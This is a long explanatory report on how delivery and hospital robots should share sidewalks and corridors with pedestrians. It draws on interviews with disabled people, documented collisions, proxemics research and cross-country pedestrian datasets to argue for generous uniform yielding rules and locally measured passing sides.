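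Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff, whom the robots were supposed to spare heavy work, then couldn't rely on them, and eight of the 16 interviewed did some of the robots' tasks themselves. This is good field evidence that delaying a robot can burden someone elsewhere, but it only weakly supports giving the robots priority, because they were already delaying the porters without benefiting them. Having the robots pull over to let a truck pass would have helped more than giving them priority.

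Tampere University's *Navigating the Future of Hospital Logistics* (2023) describes a pilot of a medicine-transport robot at a Finnish hospital. Staff asked for traffic rules for shared corridors, guidelines for emergencies and a way to tell when the robot had priority. Neither this study nor the Danish one compared deliveries with and without priority, so neither shows how much time a patient would gain.

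Urgency also doesn't reliably persuade people to make way for a robot. Babel and colleagues' paper on the human behind the robot cites an experiment in which people were less willing to help a robot than a human, even when they considered the robot's task more urgent. It also cites a simulation in which people did step aside once they knew the task was urgent, although this hurt their own performance.

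In a hospital emergency, the robot may have to get out of the way. The patent *Social Behavior Rules for a Medical Telepresence Robot* describes a robot that uses audible warnings or light patterns to recognize that a person is involved in an emergency, then moves to the side of the hallway until they have passed. The robot yields to the people at the scene even though it may be representing a doctor. The patent describes a design and doesn't show that the detection works, but its order of priority is sensible.

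### Conditions for an exception

A robot should go first only if waiting would burden the person it serves more than letting it pass would burden the people in its way. Anyone can see a wheelchair passenger or a blind person with a guide robot. In a hospital, the order record can show whether a clinician marked a medicine as urgent. A city could inspect a sidewalk robot's delivery records, but only after people had already stepped aside.

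Yielding once usually makes little difference, even when a robot is carrying urgent medicine. But thirty 12-second waits like the one at the scaffolding would add six minutes to a trip, which could matter to a patient. A hospital could avoid much of that delay by reserving a lift or choosing a quieter corridor, without asking anybody to move.

Whoever grants a robot priority should not profit from it. A clinician can meet this condition, but a delivery company deciding about its own robots cannot. A city that wanted exceptions on its sidewalks would have to define them itself and require companies to log each use. The city could then check the log for overuse, such as a company marking half its lunch deliveries as urgent, and compare it with the company's prices to see whether customers were buying priority. It is harder to stop one owner from holding several places in a queue, because whoever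 runs the queue would need to know who owns each robot.

The people who would have to wait must also be able to wait and free to refuse. A robot cannot verify that they are able to, because its cameras may recognize a wheelchair but not a painful hip or an urgent appointment. It should therefore ask, and hold back until the person lets it through. A tester can check that it holds back by standing in its way and declining to move.

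A robot's priority should last only as long as the need for it. Once a robot has delivered the medicine and is returning with an empty tray, it has no better claim to go first than any other cart. The hospital can check this by comparing the delivery time with the robot's log of when it claimed priority.

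## Which people need more time or room

When no such exception applies, the robot gives way, and its designer has to decide how much time and room to give. A brisk adult needs little of either and can make up for a robot's mistakes by sidestepping, turning back or stepping off the kerb, but many other people can't. The evidence about them comes almost entirely from delivery robots on sidewalks. Most of it is interviews and individual incidents, so it is better for learning what goes wrong than how often.

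### What differs from one person to the next

For a wheelchair user, turning can be a bigger problem than speed. The 2010 ADA Standards allow 60 inches for a wheelchair to turn around but only 36 for it to go straight, so somebody may fit into a passage and then be unable to turn back. Steering around an obstacle also takes effort, especially in a manual chair. In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users. Three worried that a robot would try to let them pass by stopping right where they were heading. Leaving the sidewalk is risky too. One interviewee said a wheelchair could sink into wet grass, and another wondered whether she could get back onto the sidewalk after going down into the road.

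Powered wheelchairs and scooters can keep pace with a person walking, but they may not stop as quickly. Emily Green explains in *Keep our pavements safe*, an article for the charity Living Streets, that the power assist on her manual wheelchair moves her at a set speed and that she may take slightly longer to stop than someone on foot.

A blind person may not know a robot is there until they touch it, and a moving robot can arrive between two sweeps of a white cane. For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), Bhat and Zhao interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people, six of whom had met delivery robots on sidewalks. One man's cane touched a moving box in San Francisco, and he had to feel it to guess what it was. A woman with low vision usually saw the robots coming but walked into one when the sun was in her face. She was more afraid of a robot breaking her cane than of being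 hurt.

Accounts of how guide dogs respond to delivery robots conflict. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), a statement by one of the largest operators, says that dogs in the company's tests with the charity Guide Dogs UK treated the robots like street furniture. Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* says that neither canes nor guide dogs detect the robots reliably. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes a robot that stopped near her and her dog. She hoped it would roll away, but it did not move and the dog sat down. A dog can be calm around a robot and still not lead anyone past it, so a test of guide dogs should include a narrow pavement.

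Deaf people may not hear a robot coming up behind them or asking to pass. Two people who sign as they walk also have to watch each other, which leaves them less attention for what is ahead. Neither Han and colleagues nor Bhat and Zhao set out to recruit deaf pedestrians, so designers have little research to guide them.

The same is true of older people, since nobody with a mobility disability in Han and colleagues' interviews was over 52. An older person with a walking frame, moving at an illustrative 0.6 metres per second, would need 20 seconds to get through the scaffolding and might also stop to rest on the way.

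Children are small and can change direction without warning, and some will run towards a robot because it looks like a toy. In an interview with Han and colleagues, a safety engineer doubted that human intervention could achieve much if a robot ran into a toddler. An adult with a pram moves more predictably but needs the kerb ramp, and the pram comes round a blind corner before the adult can see what is there. Living Streets' *Delivery Robots* lists adults with prams, disabled pedestrians and older pedestrians among the people most affected by crowded pavements.

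### People who belong together

A robot should not drive between people who are walking together. Doing so can separate a small child from a parent, cut off a blind person from a companion guiding them by voice, or block the view between two people who are signing. The robot should treat a group as one party, as wide as the whole group and as slow as its slowest member. It can go round the outside if there is room, but at a narrow place it should wait for the last person to pass.

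That wait is usually acceptable. Thirty schoolchildren in single file, a metre apart and walking at 1.0 metre per second, would clear the scaffolding in 41 seconds.

When a robot has no room to go around someone, it has to follow them. It should stay well back, because some people in Golchoubian and colleagues' survey disliked the idea of a cart behind them.

A robot can guess that people belong together if they stay close and keep the same pace for several seconds. It should lean towards assuming a group, because mistaking strangers for a group only adds a detour of a few metres, while mistaking a family for strangers may lead it to drive between a parent and a toddler. This doesn't work on a packed sidewalk, where everyone seems to be in one group, so the robot has to pull in at the edge and wait for a gap.

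### Encounters on ramps and sidewalks

The best-known encounter took place at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she saw a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp at the far side. The robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which gave her a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway. The National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ) reprints the opening of her essay about it.

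The university paused testing the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Earlier that month, another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had said that a Starship robot blocked her on a sidewalk, The Spoon's *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident* reported. Starship reviewed its footage and disputed that the robot had kept Ackerman off the sidewalk, but it updated its mapping system, according to the BBC's *Making AI delivery robots disability-friendly and 'cautious pedestrians'*.

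Most people on foot would have stepped onto the kerb beside that robot and forgotten about it. An operator who counted only collisions would have recorded a normal crossing. A rule that robots never wait on a ramp would prevent this problem without requiring the robot to recognize anyone.

On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and uses a mobility scooter for longer distances, collided with a Serve Robotics robot. He filmed the robot as it kept moving into his path and then braked. According to the company's explanation, reported in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead made the robot impede him. The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state, while Chaney was accelerating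 to get round it.

A sudden stop is safe only if the other person can also stop or swerve. A robot that can't tell which side someone will pass on should stop early, at the edge of the sidewalk, and stay there until they have passed. Serve said it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely around wheelchairs and similar devices, but that attention to mobility aids did not prevent this collision.

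Green's account comes from Leeds, where she was helping to make a film about the robots' drawbacks for a campaign that Living Streets launched in June 2026. One robot crashed into her wheelchair, and another hit it later. She wasn't hurt, and the chair wasn't damaged. She doesn't give the speeds or positions that would explain the collisions, though the operator's logs might contain them.

In September 2026 a runner in Chicago filmed several robots blocking a sidewalk (ABC7 Chicago, *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). A runner can usually get past. Han and colleagues showed 15 interviewees a picture of several robots on a sidewalk, and 14 reacted negatively. One said that if she met a line of small robots near a kerb ramp, she might stop even if she had something urgent to do. Two others hesitated even though the picture showed space between the robots, because they couldn't tell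 whether it was wide enough or what the robots would do next. Operators can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping their robots apart.

No one can calculate a rate from these cases. The closest available figures come from a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021, which recorded 40 dangerous near misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and another 60 encounters of moderate risk. The robots were mostly to blame, according to Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine. The study counted pedestrians on one campus, so it doesn't give a rate for wheelchair or cane users. Complaints probably understate the problem, since people who complain can face hostility. Chaney received death threats after his video spread, and Ackerman was accused of whining.

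### What disabled pedestrians asked for

Han and colleagues held their interviews by video call, using pictures and clips of robots of different sizes, speeds and passing distances, so most of the answers are about encounters that people imagined. Ten of the 15 participants expected to yield to the robot and described how they would get out of its way. Five would back up and leave the sidewalk, and others would move onto grass or uneven ground, shelter beside a building or take another route.

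Most of them (80%) were interested in using a delivery robot, but they wanted to be able to tell a robot to leave the sidewalk, by voice or with a button, and two wanted a direct line to its operator. Nine wanted robots to announce when they were turning, changing speed or approaching. Nine doubted that a robot could get around them properly, because people with mobility aids move differently from people on foot. Several said they would be reassured if the robot recognized their aid and adapted to it, though participants also questioned whether it could handle so many kinds of aid and ways of using them.

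The interviewees disagreed on other points. Small robots take up less room and frighten people less, but a wheelchair user may not notice one in time. Some preferred speaking to a robot because they could keep moving, while another wanted a screen because he feared the robot would not understand his accent.

All 17 of Bhat and Zhao's participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. In July 2026 the National Federation of the Blind (2026), an American membership organization, passed a resolution asking companies for audible and tactile signals and accessible apps, and asking policymakers to require nonvisual access. The Federation said the robots often run quietly, though Starship says its own make a low hum. But sound doesn't suit everyone. One of Bhat and Zhao's participants, who had a hearing disability, found the noise of a robot vacuum cleaner painful.

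The eight robotics practitioners whom Han and colleagues interviewed helped explain why such requests go unmet. An engineer at a large company said that the company did high-impact, low-effort work first. If impact means the number of people affected, features for disabled people get lower priority. A product manager at a start-up said that many start-ups would run out of money if they did the compliance work properly. One researcher suggested a cheap measure, having the robot replan its route whenever it detects somebody approaching a kerb ramp.

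These studies identify needs well, but they don't specify how many seconds a robot should wait or how many centimetres of space it should leave. A designer would have to measure both with people who use different aids.

### Four ways to decide how much to give

A robot can yield the same way to everyone, respond to each person's speed and width, recognize particular groups, or let people tell it what they need. These designs need different information and fail in different ways.

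| Design | If the robot gives too little | If it gives too much | What it learns about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield alike to everyone | Anyone slower or wider than the chosen standard gets stuck | Every trip takes longer, and a waiting robot may block others | That somebody is there |
| Respond to speed and width | It sets off while the person is still in the way | It waits a few seconds longer than necessary | Their movements over several seconds |
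| Recognize aids, canes or children | The person gets only the ordinary treatment | It waits needlessly or draws unwanted attention to someone | A probable disability or age group |
| Let people signal | Anyone who can't or doesn't signal gets only the ordinary treatment | It waits for someone who didn't need it, or for a prankster | That they asked and, with an app, perhaps who and where they are |

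**Yielding alike to everyone** is often criticized because designers tend to choose an average adult as the standard, but they could choose the person who needs the most time or room. The robot would then keep off ramps, leave 36 inches free wherever it stopped, and enter a narrow passage only once it was empty. That last rule would replace the ten-second limit, which was too short for the wheelchair user at the scaffolding. The wheelchair user would get 12 seconds and the person with the walking frame 20, without the robot having to measure either of them. The rule works equally well for someone with an invisible disability. It helps a blind person less, because they still need to know that the robot is there. The robot could announce itself to everyone, but that would soon become tiresome on a busy street.

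**Responding to speed and width** is useful where the robot has to decide before the way is clear. It helps anyone who is slow or wide for any reason, including a parent with a pram or a traveller with two suitcases. Overestimating a person's speed is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the robot measures the wheelchair user's speed as 1.2 metres per second instead of 1.0, it predicts that the 12-metre passage will be empty after ten seconds and drives in while they still have two metres to go. If it measures 0.8, it waits 15 seconds, three longer than necessary. It should therefore use the lower end of its speed estimate and check that the person is out before it moves.

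A robot that gives extra room only to slow people can also miss others who need it. It would give none to Chaney on a scooter or Green using power assist, though both needed space to stop. Nor would it give anything extra to a blind or deaf person walking at an ordinary pace, or to someone who walks normally but can't stand and wait. The privacy risk is small if the robot discards the measurements once the person has passed.

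**Recognizing mobility aids, canes or children** lets a robot respond in ways it wouldn't if it considered only speed. Starship says its robots become more cautious when they detect a wheelchair and that a human also keeps watch. If the two meet on a narrow path, the robot announces that an operator is taking over, then reverses out of the way. The procedure is sensible, but Starship publishes no figures on how often it works, and a deaf wheelchair user would miss the announcement. Starship's robots can't yet recognize canes reliably. The company told the BBC that canes are thin and that its robots seldom encounter them.

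A wheelchair or a cane is also a poor guide to who is disabled. Chaney walks short distances on crutches, so a robot that relied on such aids would classify him differently on different errands. Two of Han and colleagues' interviewees had difficulty walking but did not use a wheelchair. Someone with a heart condition, chronic pain or hearing loss may show no sign of it. If a robot is patient only with people it recognizes as disabled, other disabled people are worse off than they would be under a generous rule applied to everyone.

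The privacy risk is highest here, because a stored image labeled "wheelchair user" records somebody's disability and where and when they were seen. A human operator may be watching as well. One of Bhat and Zhao's participants, a man with low vision, said while discussing drones that being watched is especially distressing for blind people, because they can't watch in return. Coco, another delivery company, says its robots' data are "completely anonymized", according to Hot 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that Hoboken restricts sidewalk robots from storing any personal information. That protects people better than a company's promise, but it also makes it harder to check later whether the robots treated disabled people well.

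**Letting people signal** to the robot leaves the judgement to the person who knows what they need. Of the four designs, only this one can respond to a specific need that nobody can see, and a button on the robot does so without collecting a name. Japan's compulsory stop button helps, but a stopped robot may still be in the way. Participants in Han and colleagues' study wanted to be able to send the robot off the sidewalk.

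The drawback is that the person in difficulty has to act. Ackerman, in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, objected to making change depend on a bystander's ability to communicate the problem. A cane user in one of Han and colleagues' workshops said that bending or stretching to reach a button could throw her off balance. An app avoids the reaching, but the National Federation of the Blind points out that not all blind people use smartphones. Girma couldn't have heard the robot's question or seen its lights, and a toddler can't be expected to ask for anything.

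In *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, Gioino (2026) writes that Coco's robots report the obstacles they find to BlindSquare, a navigation app, as a service for blind pedestrians. That may help someone avoid a badly parked scooter, but it doesn't let them ask the robot for room.

The best arrangement is a generous uniform rule, supplemented by the other designs. The robot can wait longer when it measures a person moving slowly, call the operator when it recognizes a wheelchair, and move away when someone presses a button. None of these should reduce the time or room that the uniform rule gives, so that a person still has enough time to pass if recognition fails.

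### Whether recognizing a disability is discrimination

Some people will object to a robot sorting pedestrians by age or disability, even to help them, and the objection has some force. A robot that speaks whenever it meets someone in a wheelchair draws public attention to that person. Software that recognizes people who move slowly, so that the robot can wait for them, could also help an operator avoid the streets where they live.

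But treating everyone identically affects people unequally when they differ in what they can do. The robot on the ramp in Pittsburgh treated everyone alike, and only someone who needed the ramp was stranded in the road. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) argues on similar grounds that some bias in a robot's navigation can be positive and that removing it can harm people. Its example is a bank that lends to everybody, which treats customers equally but hurts those who can't repay. The example is awkward because the remedy is to refuse those customers a loan for their own good. An operator could use the same reasoning to make wheelchair users wait for the robot because waiting is "safer" for them.

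It is therefore defensible for a robot to recognise people who may need more time or room if it only gives them more of either, and if they want to be recognised. Several of Han and colleagues' interviewees did, and one connected recognition with robots learning to treat wheelchair users respectfully. The law often makes a similar distinction. British equality law, for example, allows more favourable treatment of disabled people but generally requires a justification for treating people differently because of their age.

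A robot seldom needs to know an adult's age. Walking speed is a better guide to how much time someone needs, since a brisk 80-year-old needs no extra time and a 30-year-old with a bad back may need a lot. For children, height is usually enough. A robot that slows down and keeps its distance from anyone under about 1.3 metres never has to decide who is a child. It will treat some short adults and most wheelchair users the same way, which delays it by only a second or two.

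## How distance and passing side differ between countries

What counts as a generous distance also depends on where the robot works. On a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide, a robot 48 centimetres wide and a person 45 centimetres wide can pass with their centres 80 centimetres apart and about 23 centimetres of sidewalk to spare. If people there want the centres 110 centimetres apart, the two no longer fit, and the robot has to wait. A 30-centimetre difference in local preference therefore changes how often the robot yields. The local passing side matters even in corridors wide enough for both.

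The evidence on distance and passing side comes from questionnaires, recordings of pedestrians, and laboratory and research robots, and none comes from commercial delivery fleets.

### Hall's zones and what later measurement changed

The 0.45 and 1.2 metres that Francis and colleagues use are the outer limits of the first two of Hall's four zones, the intimate and the personal. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, describe the intimate zone as being for lovers and close friends, and the personal zone for conversation between friends. The social zone, for conversation between other people, extends to 3.6 metres, and the public zone beyond it is the distance of a speaker from an audience. Hall based the figures on North Americans. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, end the social zone at 2.1 metres, so a designer who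 uses "Hall's social distance" should check which version it is.

Hall's zones mostly describe people who are talking to each other, not people walking past a robot. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on moving pedestrians and reports that walkers look out for collisions up to about 4.5 metres ahead and try to keep 80 centimetres from people they pass. Hall thought of personal space as a circle, but later researchers have found egg-shaped, elliptical and lopsided spaces. A planner that draws a 1.2-metre circle around everyone probably leaves too little room in front of a walker and more room at the side than most walkers use.

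Hall also divided cultures into "contact" and "noncontact" ones. People in contact cultures, which Hall placed in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world, stand closer and touch more than people in noncontact cultures, which Hall placed in North America, northern Europe and Asia. According to Sorokowska and colleagues, some later studies supported this division and others did not, the results for Asia were mixed, and nobody had examined African countries. Many of the early studies also compared foreign students with American ones in the United States, where the foreign students may already have adapted.

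### Distances marked on a questionnaire

Sorokowska and colleagues questioned 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. They recruited members of the public rather than students, through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls. Each participant saw two human figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. Participants did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone they were emotionally close to.

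As the researchers had expected, younger people preferred smaller distances, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. They had expected the same of women, but women tended to prefer larger distances than men. The researchers also tested national characteristics such as wealth, population growth and disease, and in their summary they single out temperature as explaining some of the variation. People in colder countries were happier to have those they were close to nearby, but because this finding concerns close relationships, it is of little use for a delivery robot.

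The distances participants marked on a scale are weak evidence of how much room they would want when walking past a robot. Participants imagined a stranger who approached, stopped and talked, whereas a robot passes without stopping to talk. The task didn't specify a corridor or a speed, or include a choice between passing on the left or right. It also relied on people knowing their own preferences, which Hall had given reason to doubt. The survey is good evidence that a distance tuned to young men will be too small for many other people, but it doesn't establish what distance to program.

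Such numbers also go out of date. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024) compared a survey from before the pandemic with one from May and June 2021, with nearly 14,000 responses in all. The distances people said they preferred had grown in every country, and by 54% worldwide, yet people also reported touching others more often than before. The second survey was too early to show whether the distances have shrunk again.

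### How comfort changes with distance and speed

Neggers and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt after a robot had driven past them. In their first experiment, 32 people aged 19 to 81 walked along a corridor 2.2 metres wide while a humanoid robot came towards them at 0.35 metres per second. The distance between their centres varied from 50 to 130 centimetres. Comfort, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.12 at 50 centimetres and 6.65 at 110. It rose significantly with each extra 10 centimetres up to 90, but not after that.

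The researchers described the relationship with an inverted Gaussian, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

comfort = a × (1 − e^(−d² / 2σ²))

Comfort here is measured up from the bottom of the scale, and d is the distance between centres. The curve approaches a maximum comfort of a, and σ determines how far away the robot has to be before more distance stops helping. The curve reaches 90% of its maximum when d is about 2.15 times σ.

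The fitted σ was 44 centimetres when the robot came closer with each trial and 34 when it moved further away with each trial. The 90% point was therefore 95 centimetres in the first order and 73 in the second, for the same people and robot. Neggers and colleagues think that participants compared each pass with the previous one. A comparison of comfort between two countries has to use the same order in both, because order alone could produce a 20-centimetre difference that looks cultural.

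The researchers used a rating of 6 as an example of acceptable comfort, a choice they admitted was arbitrary. That rating corresponds to 80 centimetres between the centres of the robot and the person, which left about 36 centimetres between their edges. At the same setting, a wider robot, such as one at Pennsylvania's 32-inch maximum, would leave a gap of only about 17 centimetres beside a person 45 centimetres wide. Designers should therefore specify the gap between edges.

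In the second experiment, 22 people aged 19 to 35 walked near an industrial robot that drove at 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. When it came towards them, they were generally less comfortable the faster it went. But at distances of 80 centimetres or more, they preferred 0.8 metres per second to the slowest speed, 0.35, so a robot that passes people very slowly may not please them. Perhaps they disliked the slow robot because they had to wait for it to finish or couldn't see why it was moving so slowly.

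People rated being overtaken by the robot lower than meeting it head-on, with averages of 4.55 and 5.51. Speed explains part of the gap, since the robot overtook only at its two highest speeds, but people also rated overtaking lower at each of those speeds. A robot should therefore leave more room when overtaking someone than when passing them head-on, or stay behind them.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about passing side. Participants had to walk along a marked line, so they couldn't choose a side. In the second experiment, they preferred the robot to pass on their right and overtake on their left, but a fault made the robot drift about 15 centimetres to its own left on each run. That brought it closer to people on the sides they liked less.

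In an experiment in Amsterdam, Joosse and colleagues had either a robot or a person move right up to each of 85 people, most of them Dutch, who were looking for figures on a poster. Participants showed less emotion when the robot approached, perhaps because they were more forgiving of a machine or because they heard its motor coming. But they stepped away from the robot about as much as from the person, which some pedestrians can't do. The result therefore doesn't justify letting robots come closer to people than other people do.

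All three experiments took place in the Netherlands. They provide a method and the shape of a curve, but finding out whether σ differs between countries would require repeating them elsewhere.

### Two comparisons between two countries

*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) starts from the concern that a robot developed in the United States, where strangers avoid touching, might not find a way through a crowd in Israel, where a light touch is not uncommon. A robot developed in Israel might seem aggressive in the United States.

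Researchers tested the idea without a robot by repeating in Israel a study first done on an American campus. They walked towards pedestrians in a crowd and moved left or right only when they were about a metre away. Sometimes they looked where they were going and sometimes the other way. The two runs produced 245 encounters.

The researcher and the pedestrian gently bumped into each other in about 38 of 100 encounters in Israel, compared with about three of 145 in the United States. The side the researcher moved to made more difference in the United States. When the researcher moved left, 46% of the American encounters ended in a bump, a brush or an abrupt dodge, compared with 31% when the researcher moved right. In Israel the figures were 85% and 80%, which is not a significant difference.

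The Israeli figures are inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues sort the same 100 encounters once by gaze and once by side, but about 49 went smoothly in the first count and only about 18 in the second. The number of bumps is the same in both, so the finding on contact still holds. The finding on side is less certain because it depends on the encounters that the two counts classify differently.

The American encounters took place in a hallway and the Israeli ones on an enclosed sidewalk, so differences in width and crowding may explain some of the bumping. No one asked the pedestrians whether they minded, so those who bump into each other often may tolerate it or may just lack space. Even if they do tolerate it from other people, that tolerance doesn't extend to a heavy robot.

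The other comparison, *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), used robots. It released data on 74 people from the block-tower experiment in Michigan and Toulouse. The robot in Toulouse kept further from people, drove faster and took less direct paths than the one in Michigan. But it weighed 227 kilograms and was 67 centimetres wide, while the Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and was half as wide, so culture may not be the cause of these differences.

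People's opinions of the software also differed by country. One deep-learning prediction method had the lowest discomfort rating of the five conditions in Toulouse (2.28 on a nine-point scale) and the highest in Michigan (3.00). The Michigan ratings came from only 17 people and were close together, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, operators can't assume that the software people like best in one country will also be the favourite in another. Testing both robots at both sites would have shown whether the robot or the site made the difference.

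### Eight sites in five countries

The broadest comparison so far is *ACME*, a collection of recordings that Marpally, Wang and colleagues described in July 2026. Eight teams in five countries recorded seven types of robot, by the researchers' count. The robots' own sensors supplied 29.35 hours of data. Overhead cameras at seven of the sites tracked pedestrians for 43.5 hours and yielded about 72,000 paths, which people checked and corrected.

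| Site | Robot | Robot data (hours) | Overhead data (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | Four-legged robot | 6.54 | 10.01 |
| Miraikan science museum, Japan | Suitcase-shaped robot | 7.53 | 12.39 |
| Keio University, Japan | Suitcase-shaped robot | 1.35 | 3.84 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | Suitcase-shaped robot | 1.56 | 2.65 |
| University of Michigan, US | Slim mobile robot | 3.20 | 5.10 |
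| George Mason University, US | Four-wheeled rover | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| University of Bonn, Germany | Four-legged robot | 2.43 | 7.27 |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | Tall mobile robot | 3.29 | None |

None of the robots drove itself. Operators steered five of the robots by remote control, from as far away as was safe, so that passers-by would think the robot was autonomous. At the other three sites, someone walked along holding the suitcase, and pedestrians mostly reacted to that person. The robot recordings therefore show how operators in each place thought a robot should behave. About 29% of the 3,013 runs included a narrow corridor, but only 10% included a doorway or lift.

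**Walking speed.** People walked fastest in Bonn and Singapore and more slowly at the two Japanese sites. Within a site, speed hardly changed between open areas, wide corridors and narrow ones. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a place affect speed more than its layout does.

For every pair of moving people who came within four metres of each other, the researchers recorded how close they got and in which direction. In open areas, people kept a similar distance in front of them everywhere, though slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors, this frontal distance was larger in the United States and Singapore, at nearly 2.5 metres. Everywhere with data on both layouts, people accepted less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas.

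In the same pairs, pedestrians in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but this tendency was weaker in narrow corridors. Passing side therefore roughly matched driving side in all four countries. At the crowded Asian sites, people also followed one another closely and formed lanes, which leaves less choice of side.

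That weakness in narrow corridors matters for a robot because guessing the wrong side causes the most trouble there. A robot in Singapore could keep left in a wide hall and suit most people, but in a narrow corridor it should wait to see which side the other person takes.

Marpally and colleagues also ran existing software on the ACME recordings. Two models that steer from camera images, ViNT and NoMaD, ended up 0.85 and 1.44 metres from where the human-steered robot had gone. Their errors were 0.46 and 0.79 metres on SCAND, an older collection, but both models had trained on it. On a third collection, MuSoHu, they did about as badly as on ACME. A conventional planner failed on ACME at least twice as often as on either of the other collections, mainly because somebody was standing where it planned to go.

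Software that predicts pedestrians' paths lost more accuracy. MoFlow, the best of the five models on older recordings, was off by 0.41 metres after 4.8 seconds on those recordings and by 1.06 metres for the moving people in ACME. These figures understate the error a robot would face, because they count only the closest of 20 guesses, and a robot in a corridor has to act before it knows which guess was right. The tests are good evidence that software gets worse in unfamiliar places, but the researchers didn't break the errors down by country, so crowding could explain the decline as well as culture could.

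### Country or setting

Seven of the eight ACME sites are university campuses and the eighth is a museum, so differences between countries are mixed up with differences between settings. Singapore and the museum also supply nearly three quarters of the pedestrian paths. One way to separate the two kinds of difference is to check whether sites in the same country agree and whether the setting would predict the same result.

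Passing side seems to vary by country rather than by type of site. People pass on the same side in wide corridors at all three American campuses, and on that side in open areas in Germany, which also drives on the right. Both the right-passing and the left-passing countries include campuses, so a campus setting can't explain the difference. The evidence for narrow corridors is more limited because it comes only from Carnegie Mellon, Singapore and the museum.

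The speed comparison between countries is unreliable because the recordings come from different settings. Bonn and Singapore have little in common culturally, but all of the Bonn recordings and many of the Singapore ones were made outdoors, where people have room to stride. The Japanese data come from one crowded campus and a museum, where visitors slow down to look at the exhibits. They are weak evidence that Japanese pedestrians are slow, and a poor basis for setting a robot's waiting time.

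Spacing is no better as evidence of a difference between countries, because people were closer together where it was crowded and all the Japanese corridors in the comparison are in the museum. Marpally and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about culture from how much room people leave at their sides, since two corridors both classed as "narrow" may differ in width.

The effects of country and robot also can't be separated, because Singapore, Germany and Spain each had only one robot. The comparison of speeds leaves out anyone whose average was below 0.5 metres per second, which could easily exclude somebody with a walking frame who moves at 0.6 metres per second and stops to rest. To learn what differs by country, researchers would have to test the same robots in hospitals, stations and shopping streets in each country.

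### Setting distance and side in a new place

An operator can learn how people behave in a particular corridor without knowing how much of that behavior is cultural. Before the robot arrives, someone should watch the places where it will meet people, at busy and quiet times, and record which side people take, how much room they leave and how fast they walk. They should record narrow places separately, since people may behave differently there than in the main hall.

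Observing fifty head-on meetings is enough for a first decision about which side the robot should pass on. If people pass on the right in 35 of them, or 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which rules out an even split. The robot can then keep right by default. If people pass on the right in only 28 of the 50, there may be no local custom, and the robot should choose a side early, make its choice obvious and change it if the other person has already chosen differently. A group walking together should count once.

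The count will miss people who avoid the place when it is busy and those who never go there because it is hard to use. The operator should invite some of them, including people who use wheelchairs, walking frames and canes, to pass the robot at several distances and speeds. Running these passes in random order avoids the problem that Neggers and colleagues ran into.

Safety distances should not depend on custom, because the calculation is the same in every country. A robot needs enough space ahead of it to cover the distance it travels while reacting and braking, the error in its position estimates, and the distance the other person covers in the meantime. For illustration, a robot might drive at 1.5 metres per second, react in 0.3 seconds, brake at 1.5 metres per second squared and have a position error of up to 10 centimetres. It needs 1.3 metres for itself, and a person approaching at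 1.4 metres per second covers another 1.8 metres before it stops, for a total of 3.1 metres. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second instead, the total falls to about 1.2 metres.

The minimum side gap must allow for steering errors, such as the 15-centimetre drift in Eindhoven, and the robot must leave enough clear width for a wheelchair. Local measurements may increase these minimums but never reduce them. In a crowded market where people brush past one another, the robot should slow down or wait, because a bump from a machine can injure someone who would not be hurt by a bump from a shoulder. Legal duties to yield apply whatever the local custom.

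The first settings will be partly wrong, because people behave differently around a robot. The operator should count how often people step aside, stop or switch sides as it approaches, and compare this with what they did before it was introduced. If the count goes up, the robot should immediately give people more room. The operator should reduce that room only after a new trial with the people who need it most. They should also repeat the measurements when the building's use changes, and after any event that might change people's habits, as the pandemic did.

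### Why appearance is no guide to preference

These measurements don't justify guessing a person's preferences from their apparent ethnicity, because a country's average describes the people there, whatever their ethnicity. Someone in Michigan whom a classifier labels Japanese may have grown up there and keep right like everyone else, and a blond person in Tokyo may have lived in Japan for 30 years. An operator whose robot passed one ethnic group more closely because of a national average would be directly discriminating.

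The same applies to the gender and age differences that Sorokowska and colleagues found. If women and older people prefer more room on average, the operator can set the robot to give everyone more room, so it doesn't have to classify anyone.

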